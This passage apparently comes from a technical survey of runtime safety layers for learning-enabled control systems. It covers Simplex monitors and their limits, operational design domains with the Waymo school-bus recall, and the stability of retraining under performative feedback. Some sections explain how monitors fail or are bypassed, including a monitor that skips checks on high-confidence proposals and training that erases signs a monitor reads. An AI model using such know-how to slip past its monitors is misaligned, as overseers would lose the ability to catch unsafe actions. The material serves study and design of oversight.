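Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever leaves the monitor's estimated range. Each ε is the probability that the monitor miscalculates the permitted set at that step, which is zero if the monitor uses a fixed, correct rule. The last term, η, is the risk that remains in the design-time safety argument, including the proof for the fallback controller. None of these terms depends on the advanced controller, so the bound holds even if developers replace that controller mid-run. Classic Simplex assumes that the monitor observes the full state and switches by a fixed rule, which leaves only η.

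Γ is easy to underestimate. If a monitor tracks 13 independent quantities with a 95% interval for each, all 13 intervals are right only 51% of the time. The guarantee must also cover the whole run. If an engineer knows only that each check has a 1% risk, the upper bound on the total risk reaches 100% after 100 checks, or five seconds at 20 checks per second.

The theorem also needs a no-bypass rule. Any proposal outside the set must trigger the fallback controller, and the advanced controller must have no other route to the actuators. Unverified information from the advanced controller also must not add unsafe actions to the set. Wan and colleagues describe one violation, a monitor that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence. Synergistic Simplex, the self-driving design that takes lane estimates from the learned system, seems to break the rule too, because a wrong lane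 estimate can cancel braking that the car needed.

### What no monitor can decide

Suppose the same car is 55 metres from the wall and the controller proposes to hold its speed for another half-second, which would leave 45 metres. On a dry road the car needs 40 metres to stop, as before, so the proposal is viable. If rain cuts braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, it needs

20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres,

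and the proposal is not viable.

Let α be the monitor's permitted risk of certifying a bad set on the wet road, and β the probability that it blocks this harmless action on the dry one. Let δ measure how well its observations distinguish the two roads, as the largest difference in probability that any set of observations can have between them. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the sensors can't distinguish wet roads from dry ones, δ is zero, and a monitor that permits the action 90% of the time on dry roads also permits it 90% of the time on wet ones. With δ = 0.6 and a permitted risk of 5%, the monitor must block the action at least 35% of the time when it is harmless. A better algorithm can't lower that minimum, but better sensors, or a tap on the brakes to test the grip, could do so by raising δ.

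The car can be safe without determining whether the road is wet. Braking at once from 55 metres works on both roads. Designers can also rule out the wet road in advance, for instance by keeping the car indoors.

### When the plant model is wrong

Wan and colleagues do not specify how to calculate which actions are viable, which requires a model of the plant. If the layer still uses a dry-road braking model on the wet road and waits to brake until 40 metres remain, the car hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 40), or about 8.9 metres per second (32 kilometres an hour). The bound does not reflect this danger, because the designers calculated η for a dry road.

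Retraining affects how much such a modelling error matters. A checkpoint that always brakes early never needs the safety layer, so the error does no harm. If a later checkpoint learns to drive right up to the layer's limit, it depends on the wrong number every time and can crash, even though the proof hasn't changed.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a wheeled robot and its model. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Their version of Simplex has two fallback controllers, a faster one and a slower one that can recover from more states. The monitor permits a command if at least one of them could recover from the resulting state. To test the safety layer, they reversed the advanced controller's steering and varied how many 0.05-second steps the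 monitor looked ahead.

| Steps ahead | Largest deviation, simulation with the layer's own equations | Largest deviation, simulation with wheel slip (circular path) | Largest deviation, real robot (circular paths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

When the plant followed the layer's equations, one step was enough in all 4,000 runs. In the more realistic simulation, ten steps appeared to be the best setting. With ten steps, the physical robot stayed within the limit when it used either fallback controller alone, but it broke the limit three times in 43 interventions when the monitor could switch between them.

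Only 15 steps worked in every configuration. That result covers 70 interventions. If they were independent, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4% per intervention. Jäger and colleagues found the margin by trial, and they suggest adding wheel slip and actuator delays to the verified model so that the margin could be derived from a proof. They also tested the layer on an urban track with a neural network trained on manual driving. Looking 12 steps ahead, the layer kept the robot within 0.41 metres of the path in three runs.

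### Learning the limits from data

The safety layer could learn from experience how the plant behaves, but it would need a guarantee for the period before it has learned enough. Every known method bases that guarantee on an assumption made beforehand.

Many methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and puts an uncertainty band around the prediction. The band is narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts with a controller that is stable in a small region. Its algorithm extends the region only to states where a Lyapunov function would fall for every plant inside the band. It then collects data where the band is widest within the region, which narrows the band and lets the region grow.

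The guarantee requires a safe starting controller, a plant whose response changes at a limited rate, and a band that contains the true plant everywhere with high probability. In a simulation, the algorithm trained a neural network to balance a pendulum, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the safe region had grown, and the pendulum never fell. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the band's width with a fixed factor of 2, because the width the guarantee requires made learning slow. They acknowledge that this gives high probability for each state separately, not for all states together. A monitor that tests each proposal separately has much the same gap.

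This shortcut is common. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists implementations that use fixed factors of 2, 3 or 4 in place of the valid bound. These implementations belong to a related family of algorithms, which tune a controller's parameters by trying only settings estimated to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that such factors can produce significant errors even in fairly easy cases. But the valid bound depends on a norm, a number that measures how irregular the unknown function is, and the three researchers know of no way to derive a limit on this number from ordinary engineering knowledge. When they used a wrong limit in experiments, the algorithm tried unsafe settings.

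Their alternative relies only on a maximum rate of change L and a maximum measurement error E. If a setting x scored y, any other setting x′ scores at least

y − E − L|x − x′|.

Suppose a gain of 3.5 scores 6 with an error of at most 1, the score changes by at most L = 10 per unit of gain, and any score below 0 is unsafe. The true score at 3.5 is then at least 5, so all gains from 3 to 4 are safe to try. An engineer may be able to get L from physics or a detailed simulation.

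*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that rates of change are about as hard to estimate as norms, so it estimates the norm from data instead, deliberately erring on the high side, and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. But measurements from settings known to be safe can support conclusions about untried settings only if some assumption links the two.

### A filter that checks its own model

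In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) built a data-driven safety filter for a small quadrotor. The filter assumes that unknown forces always push in the worst direction, within limits that a Gaussian process estimates from flight data. From this it calculates a safe set and a recovery action for each state. It overrides the learning controller at the edge of the set and whenever new measurements cast doubt on the estimated limits.

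In one flight, the quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained controller and fell. The filter, using fixed limits, stopped the fall above the floor, and after about a minute the quadrotor was roughly following its path. In another flight, the filter recalculated its safe set after only ten seconds of data and made the set too large. The forces it then measured kept approaching the estimated limits, so it held the aircraft away from the ground until it had better data.

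Fisac and colleagues gave the self-check its clearest test by switching on a fan that the model did not include. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the aircraft out of the disturbed air. The filter had time to react because the fan's effect grew gradually towards the floor, and it might not have had time if a sudden gust had struck close to the floor.

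The guarantee from Fisac and colleagues assumes that the filter sees the full state and that the unknown force depends on the state alone, changes smoothly and fits the Gaussian process. A force that depends only on the state cannot change from one day to the next, so this is again an assumption of stationarity. For slow changes, they suggest treating time as another input, so that old measurements count for less. Their faster check, which they used in flight, guarantees safety only locally.

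### Adaptive barrier functions

A safety layer can learn from less data if its designers know the form of the plant's equations and lack only a few parameter values. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* combined the barrier condition with an adaptation rule and proved that the plant stays safe despite unknown parameters, provided a suitable barrier function exists. This early version was strict because it never let the state move towards the edge of the safe set.

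Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, construct one barrier function for each possible model and use the parameter estimate to select among them. Selection alone does not guarantee safety, so they also adjust the adaptation speed during operation. Wang and Xu (2023), in *Adaptive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, use data to narrow the range of the unknown parameters. They demonstrate the method in simulation.

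In the braking example, tighter limits reduce the stopping distance the layer must allow. If the designers know only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the layer must allow 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If data show that the brakes deliver at least 4.8, about 42 metres is enough. But gentle braking reveals little about full braking, so a car that never brakes hard may have to keep the wider margin. If ice reduces braking to 3, which is outside both the original range and the tightened one, the car needs 67 metres.

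*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) derives its adaptation rule from a single energy function that combines the distance to danger, the tracking error and the parameter error. The guarantee requires the unknown parameters to enter the equations linearly and have known bounds. It doesn't require persistent excitation, so the layer can be safe without ever finding the parameters' true values. In simulations, including one of a drone flying through a narrow gate, the method stayed safe and recovered performance that worst-case designs lose. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) also don't require persistent excitation, and they prove that their controller can be safe with almost no unnecessary caution. They assume that sensors measure every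 state and that the unknown forces act through the same channels as the controls.

### Retraining the controller after an override

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, keeps the safety layer fixed and uses its interventions to improve the advanced controller, a neural network. While the fallback controller operates the plant, the network continues to propose commands. A simulation predicts what each command would have done, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have led to a state from which the fallback controller could not recover. The layer later returns control to the retrained network.

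Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. The layer intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. They ran the network without the layer from 1,000 starting points, both before and after retraining. The number of runs that reached a point where the layer would have intervened fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Even three million additional steps of ordinary training helped less.

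What the network learns from matters a great deal. In a pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues replaced each dangerous command with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacement. Without the layer, the resulting networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that received a penalty for their own dangerous commands issued none. A layer that silently corrects a learning controller can therefore leave it permanently dependent on the layer. (Penalties have a risk of their own where a monitor reads a model's outputs, since training can remove the signs it looks for.)

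The safety guarantee depends on a verified fallback controller, full observation and a correct plant model. If the model is wrong, the layer intervenes too late, and the training signal also rewards the network for driving up to the wrong limit.

### Tasks without a safe set

Every method so far needs someone to write down which states are harmful. An engineer can do that for a car, a drone or an insulin pump in terms of distances and concentrations. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using large general-purpose models as assistants within such machines and independently checking their outputs wherever someone can formally specify what counts as correct.

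Much open-ended language work has no such specification. Whether a paragraph of medical advice is safe depends on who reads it, what else they know and what they do next, so developers cannot list every harmful paragraph. Refusing is not always a safe fallback, since it can hurt someone who needs an answer quickly. Developers can still write exact rules for some actions, such as a limit on payments or a ban on deleting files outside one folder, and a safety layer can enforce those.

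A developer may instead have a second trained model score each answer and release the first one that passes. This is a statistical test of one answer at a time, so the chance of releasing a harmful answer can rise with every retry.

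## Does restricting where a system operates contain changes inside it?

A safety layer needs a definition of harm. Where nobody can supply one, engineers can still restrict the conditions in which a system runs, for example by keeping a driverless car off freeways. These conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD). The standard definition is in J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation from the engineers' association SAE International (2018). An ODD covers the weather, places, times of day, and kinds of road and traffic that the designers built the system for.

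ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, groups such conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle's own motion. The specification for an imaginary robotaxi might include:

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | mapped city streets | freeways, unpaved roads |
| Environment | day or night, light rain, visibility of at least 70 m | snow, ice, floods |
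| Dynamic elements | ordinary traffic, own speed up to 20 m/s (72 km/h) | police directing traffic by hand |

### Leaving the domain

According to guidance from the University of York, developers must show that the vehicle is safe inside its domain, that it detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. It can do this by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition, typically a stop at the roadside. Under J3016, a Level 3 car may rely on a driver to take over, while a Level 4 car must reach the safe state by itself.

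Handing control to a driver and stopping the car both take time. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres first. The system must either predict the boundary of its domain that far ahead or keep driving adequately for 200 metres outside it. Predicting a boundary drawn on a map is easy, but predicting a fog bank is hard. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a level crossing. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has criticised the term "minimal risk condition" as ambiguous.

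### One domain for the aircraft, another for the network

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* uses two terms where J3016 uses one. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the ODD describes those for the learned component inside it. The two can differ, so an aircraft may land at night even if its runway-detection network works only by day, as long as the pilots use other instruments at night.

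The component's domain also determines its training data. Torens and Gupta's *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* summarises EASA's advice that developers should define the operating conditions first, then train and certify the component for them. During operation, a monitor should check that the conditions still match the training data.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The network's operating domain requires a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible in the image, in clear daylight. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, within 4 degrees of the centreline, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within set limits of roll, pitch and yaw. There must be only one runway for which the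 aircraft's position is within these limits.

Only 64% of the 12,212 images in an existing training set were within the position and attitude limits, and the rest were discarded. The dataset had no weather records, so that part of the domain could not be checked.

### Conditions outside, changes inside

Specifying an operating domain limits the conditions around a component but not how the component itself changes, so a domain that suited one checkpoint may not suit the next.

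Suppose the robotaxi, like the car in the earlier braking example, needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, including 10 metres for the delay before the brakes act. In fog, its camera network recognises a stationary car at 80% of the visibility distance. It therefore needs visibility of

50/0.8 = 62.5 metres,

and the limit of 70 metres in the table leaves some margin.

A new checkpoint recognises more kinds of vehicle in clear weather, so its average test score rises. In fog, however, it recognises a stationary car only at half the visibility distance, so it now needs visibility of 100 metres. When visibility is 70 metres, the taxi detects the car 35 metres ahead, brakes over the last 25 and hits it at

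√(400 − 2 × 5 × 25) ≈ 12.2 metres per second,

or 44 kilometres an hour. The fog sensor is accurate, and the taxi never leaves its domain.

Dario and colleagues call the set of inputs that a model handles correctly its model scope, and they point out that different models have different scopes. The safety argument for version 1 assumes that the domain, C, lies inside that version's scope, M₁, apart from a tolerable rate of errors. An update replaces M₁ with a new scope, M₂, and nothing about M₁ proves that C lies inside M₂.

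Even the first version of a learned component will fail on some inputs inside its operating domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A rare European sign is within the detector's domain, unlike a Chinese sign, but the detector may still fail on it because few training images contained it, or because the detector did not learn it under the training settings that gave the best overall score. Retraining can correct one such failure and introduce another.

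Developers could recalculate the domain for each checkpoint. In the fog example, they would raise the visibility limit to 100 metres or lower the speed limit to about 16 metres per second. But they would first have to test how the new version behaves in fog, and a fixed domain seemed to make that testing unnecessary.

Some restrictions protect people whatever the component does. If a shuttle runs on a fenced site without pedestrians, no update can make it hit one. The 70-metre limit does not give this protection, because it depends on what the network can do in fog. A safety argument should therefore separate restrictions that keep people out of the system's reach from those that rely on the component's abilities.

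### Waymo and the school buses

The robotaxi company Waymo had this problem in 2025 with a software release for its driverless cars. Waymo describes it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Waymo's software already had features that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. Waymo found that the old features caused this only in combination with the new release. This resembles the asynchronous evolution that Leveson describes in the Ariane 5 rocket.

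Waymo did not say whether the change included retraining. The case is relevant either way, because a new version behaved differently in conditions the company had approved, and school buses are an ordinary part of city traffic.

For about two months, restricting the domain did not protect against the fault. The release was on most cars by mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour.

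A narrower domain could have helped once people knew about the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, which had counted 19 incidents, asked Waymo to stop operating when pupils usually travelled, according to an email from the regulator to the company (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo considered its software corrections sufficient and declined to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

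In 2026 Waymo did narrow the operating domain for two other faults. After an empty car slowed but did not stop for a flooded road, the company used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that it did this on the day of the incident, before it had a software remedy. The company also restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones, as described in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Such restrictions are quick and useful when a known fault is tied to a place, a time or the weather, but they can't be designed for a fault that nobody has found yet.

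Whether the November update solved the school-bus problem is still in dispute. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes an incident on 12 January in clear, dry daylight. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The immediate cause was a person's mistake, which a software correction to the priority-vehicle features would not have prevented.

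In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

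### How well can monitors detect the boundary?

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on their runway network.

- A domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted ranges.
- An input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected values that were extreme by the standards of the training images.
- A model monitor recorded the ranges of the network's internal values during correct detections, and rejected an image if they fell outside those ranges.

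The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. All figures are percentages of the whole test set, except those in the last column, which are calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
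|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors stopped almost half the errors, but they also rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have stopped 8.2 of the 20.2 percentage points of error. An image that passed all three monitors was only slightly more likely to be classified correctly than an unchecked one. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors and a small network to illustrate the method, so other designs may perform considerably better.

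Monitors can be more effective against plainly abnormal inputs. With heavy blur, the network failed on 61.6% of images, and the input monitor rejected every image. In moderate fog, the same monitor stopped about three quarters of the errors, but 58.7% of all images were ones it rejected even though the network had handled them correctly. The model monitor did badly when the images were damaged. Under the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images, and this monitor stopped the errors on only 4.7% of images. Dario and colleagues explain that it relies on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs.

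Retraining affects the three monitors differently. The position limits remain usable after an update, but they contain no information about what the network can do. Developers would need to set new thresholds for the input monitor if the training images changed. The model monitor is the most closely tied to the network's errors, and developers would have to rebuild it for every checkpoint because new weights produce new internal values.

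An input monitor also cannot detect an internal change while the inputs stay ordinary. A Waymo car waiting behind a school bus on a dry street in daylight probably received only ordinary inputs.

### Domains for general-purpose models

Hodge and colleagues note that a car with full (Level 5) autonomy would have the whole world as its domain. A language model that people may use for anything also has a domain that excludes nothing, so the domain doesn't help in deciding what to test.

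*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining the domain for each application instead. Khlaaf's scheme covers the field of application, the people involved, the interfaces and data through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at risk. Developers would carry out a separate risk assessment for every intended use. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. She thinks insisting on first evaluating a general model for all conceivable tasks would be unproductive.

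An aircraft type changes rarely, whereas one new checkpoint can change a model in all its applications at once. If 40 applications shared a model that was updated monthly, and each update required a new assessment of each application, the developers and users would face 480 assessments a year.

AI safety researchers in the system-safety tradition doubt that restricting where a system operates can make general models safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron", because greater generality brings greater complexity and more sources of hazard, and recommends simpler models for many safety-critical uses. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, adds that general models weaken the incentive to define a task before deployment. An organisation had to describe and measure the task to build a narrow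 tool, but it can deploy a general model without doing either.

Despite both objections, an organisation that has settled on one task can write a domain for it. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) does so for software agents that defend computer networks, listing the permitted assets, times, kinds of data and actions. In its worked example, an agent may isolate a single machine outside the production systems during supervised normal operation. It may not revoke credentials across a whole organisation, act during maintenance, or handle sensitive personal data without prior authorisation. Kang and colleagues tested the scheme only on invented scenarios. In one, an agent mistakes an approved bulk transfer of files for ransomware and cuts off a server, and the audit traces the error to missing information about the transfer.

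The list of actions is the most robust part of such a domain. If ordinary access controls deny the agent the power to revoke credentials, retraining cannot give it that power. The conditions are less secure. Kang and colleagues allow temporary exceptions, such as when a severe ransomware alert justifies isolating a production machine. If the learned agent rated the alert's severity, retraining could change how often the exception applied.

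Language systems can also be hard to keep within a restricted domain, because it is difficult to detect when a request falls outside it. A clinic might restrict an assistant to booking appointments, but a patient might ask during a booking whether to skip a dose before the visit. A sensor can measure visibility in metres, but recognising that this question is outside the domain requires something that can interpret text. In practice that is often another trained model, which makes its own errors and changes when it is updated.

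## When does retraining a model on data it has influenced settle down?

A system often helps to produce the conditions it operates in, but an operating domain describes those conditions as though it did not. For example, when a bank's model estimates a high risk of default, the bank charges the applicant more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. When the bank retrains the model, the new data come from loans whose interest rates depended on the old model's estimates.

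Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this loop into mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the data D(θ) that people produce while that model is in use. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. Retraining then means

next θ = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over data z from D(θ).

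Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data it produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

One of their examples shows the difference, adapted here to a video service that predicts whether viewers will finish a film. Without promotion, viewers finish 70% of films of one kind and 30% of the other. The service promotes films it expects people to finish, so the true rate rises by 2 points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points below. A prediction of 70% therefore produces a rate of 74%. Repeated retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, and it converges to 75%, where the prediction matches the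 rate.

The optimal model predicts 83.3% for the same films, although viewers finish only 76.7% of them. Its mean squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes viewers' behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict.

### Why weak influence makes retraining converge

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

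εβ/γ < 1.

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one set of data into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how much a shift in the data can tilt the loss, by limiting the change in its gradient.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss. If someone tilts a bowl, its lowest point moves less when the sides are steeply curved.

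The proof compares two models that are a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr, so the gradients of the two average losses differ by at most βεr at any point. At the model that is best for the second set of data, the second gradient is zero, so the first is at most βεr. But a loss with curvature γ has a gradient of at least γs at a distance s from its minimum. The two retrained models are therefore at most s = (εβ/γ)r apart. (If the minimum lies on the edge of the permitted range, the gradient need not be zero, but a slightly longer argument gives the same bound.)

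A contraction is a map that brings every pair of points closer by a fixed factor, and repeating it leads to a single fixed point. If retraining is a contraction with a factor of 0.5, seven rounds remove 99% of the distance to the stable model. With a factor of 0.9, this takes 44 rounds.

### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose a navigation service predicts the probability of a jam on a certain road. If the prediction is 50% or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If it is lower, they all take the road and jam it. A service that retrains on only the latest day's data alternates between predicting 0% and 100% forever, and no stable model exists. The data jump when the prediction crosses 50%, so no finite ε bounds how much they change relative to the prediction.

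Such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. In data from Wisconsin, pupils just below the threshold were much more likely to graduate than those above it.

Whether retraining settles also depends on the loss's curvature. If the loss is linear in θ, its minimum lies at one end of the permitted range, and a slight change in slope can move it to the other end. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the model affects the data. They also construct a loss with a kink for which retraining oscillates forever.

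None of the conditions can be dropped in general, but a particular loop may converge without meeting them. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank whose applicants adjusted three of ten recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Exact retraining converged within a few rounds when the sensitivity was small but did not converge when it was large. Retraining by single gradient steps also converged at small sensitivities, although none of the sensitivities they tested met the stricter condition for that method.

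The theorem applies poorly to neural networks because their loss is not convex in the weights. Two networks with different weights can also make identical predictions, and people respond to the predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its weights.

If the influence is strong, a stable model may exist but be very hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that just above a ratio of 1, finding even one approximately stable model becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. This holds even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters, if the parameters are confined to a box. They also prove that any method that works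 by retraining and observing the result needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

### A recursion for watch time

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a simpler loop that one can solve completely. A video platform predicts how long people will watch a video. The actual time depends partly on the video's quality, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and partly on the prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. On average,

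watch time = a × signal + b × current prediction.

The platform retrains by least squares, with a penalty d on large predictions. This gives

next model = (a × signal + b × current model)/(1 + d).

Each round of retraining multiplies the error by b/(1 + d), so retraining converges when |b| < 1 + d. The limit is a/(1 + d − b) times the signal. Let the signal be 10 minutes, a = 1, and the first prediction zero.

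| Round | b = 0.5, d = 0 | b = 1.5, d = 0 | b = 1.5, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 132 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 1,133 | 18.9 |
| Limit | 20 | none | 20 |

The penalty makes a runaway loop converge to twice the signal, the same limit as with weak feedback. It works much like leakage in an adaptive controller, and it also reduces accuracy. With b = 0.5 and no penalty, a prediction of 20 minutes leads people to watch for 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes, so the prediction is correct. With b = 1.5 and d = 1, the prediction is still 20 minutes, but people watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40. Retraining never corrects this error, because the penalty halves the fitted value of 40 to 20 every time.

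Without the penalty, the only stable prediction at b = 1.5 is −20 minutes, since 10 + 1.5 × (−20) = −20. But a watch time can't be negative, and retraining moves predictions away from this value. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation, the general name for such penalties, can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Here the penalty instead replaced a meaningless equilibrium with one that is plausible but wrong by half.

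Hardt shows that a developer can calculate the feedback from three successive models. With the penalty, the first predictions are 0, 5 and 8.75. The second change is 0.75 times the first, so b = 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and the part of the watch time that comes from quality is 2 × (5 − 0.75 × 0) = 10 minutes. The method works only if the signal and the feedback strength stay constant. If either changes between updates, the ratio will reflect both that change and the feedback.

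### What stable signals preserve

In Hardt's account, retraining preserves the ranking of items by quality but not the absolute numbers. If b is the same for every video, then in the limit retraining multiplies every signal by the same factor, so the best video still ranks first. This holds for any strength of positive feedback if the penalty is large enough.

If only the ranking matters, a developer can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size before each release. Hardt proves that the predictions then converge to the direction of the signal, and that each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the two by at most b/(a + b). If nine tenths of the influence on clicks comes from the display and one tenth from quality, that factor is 0.9. Predictions that start unrelated to quality, at a right angle to it, come within about 1 degree of it after 44 updates. With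 monthly updates this takes almost four years, and quality must not change during that time.

The same mathematics applies to a language model that learns partly from text it generated. Suppose its first version learned from flawed data, and each later training set is 10% fresh human text and 90% output from the latest version. The gap to human text then shrinks by a tenth per round and halves in seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old text and adds the same mixture each round, the gap takes about 1,500 rounds to halve, assuming the first training set is as large as each addition. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they leave out the sampling errors that cause model collapse.

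The ranking guarantee fails when feedback is uneven. Take two groups of borrowers, with underlying default risks of 5% and 4%. Suppose that higher interest affects the second group more because its members have less in savings, so b is 0.2 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. The stable predictions are

5%/(1 − 0.2) = 6.25% and 4%/(1 − 0.6) = 10%.

Both predictions are accurate, because the borrowers do default at the predicted rates. But the group with the lower underlying risk pays the higher interest, and the bank's records appear to justify this. An audit that compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong.

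A stable model does not necessarily have a low loss. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the data. This distance can be large when the model strongly influences the data, and Farina and Perdomo cite examples in which the stable model has the highest loss of any model.

Convergence doesn't guarantee safety, because the loss measures prediction error, not harm. If more than 30 minutes of viewing harms a child, the loop with b = 0.5 converges to a harmless 20 minutes, but the loop with b = 1.5 and d = 1 converges to 40 minutes of actual viewing, which is outside the safe set.

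### Randomising over many versions

Farina and Perdomo avoid the conditions on the data by weakening the requirement from a single stable model to a stable mixture, in which the developer picks one of several versions of the model at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data that these versions produce together.

Farina and Perdomo prove a theorem about online algorithms, which update a model after each new observation. An algorithm's regret is the total loss of its successive models minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. A low-regret algorithm's average regret per round tends to zero, whatever data arrive. By their theorem, an equal mixture of the T models that such an algorithm produces over T rounds is stable to within regret/T, for every distribution map.

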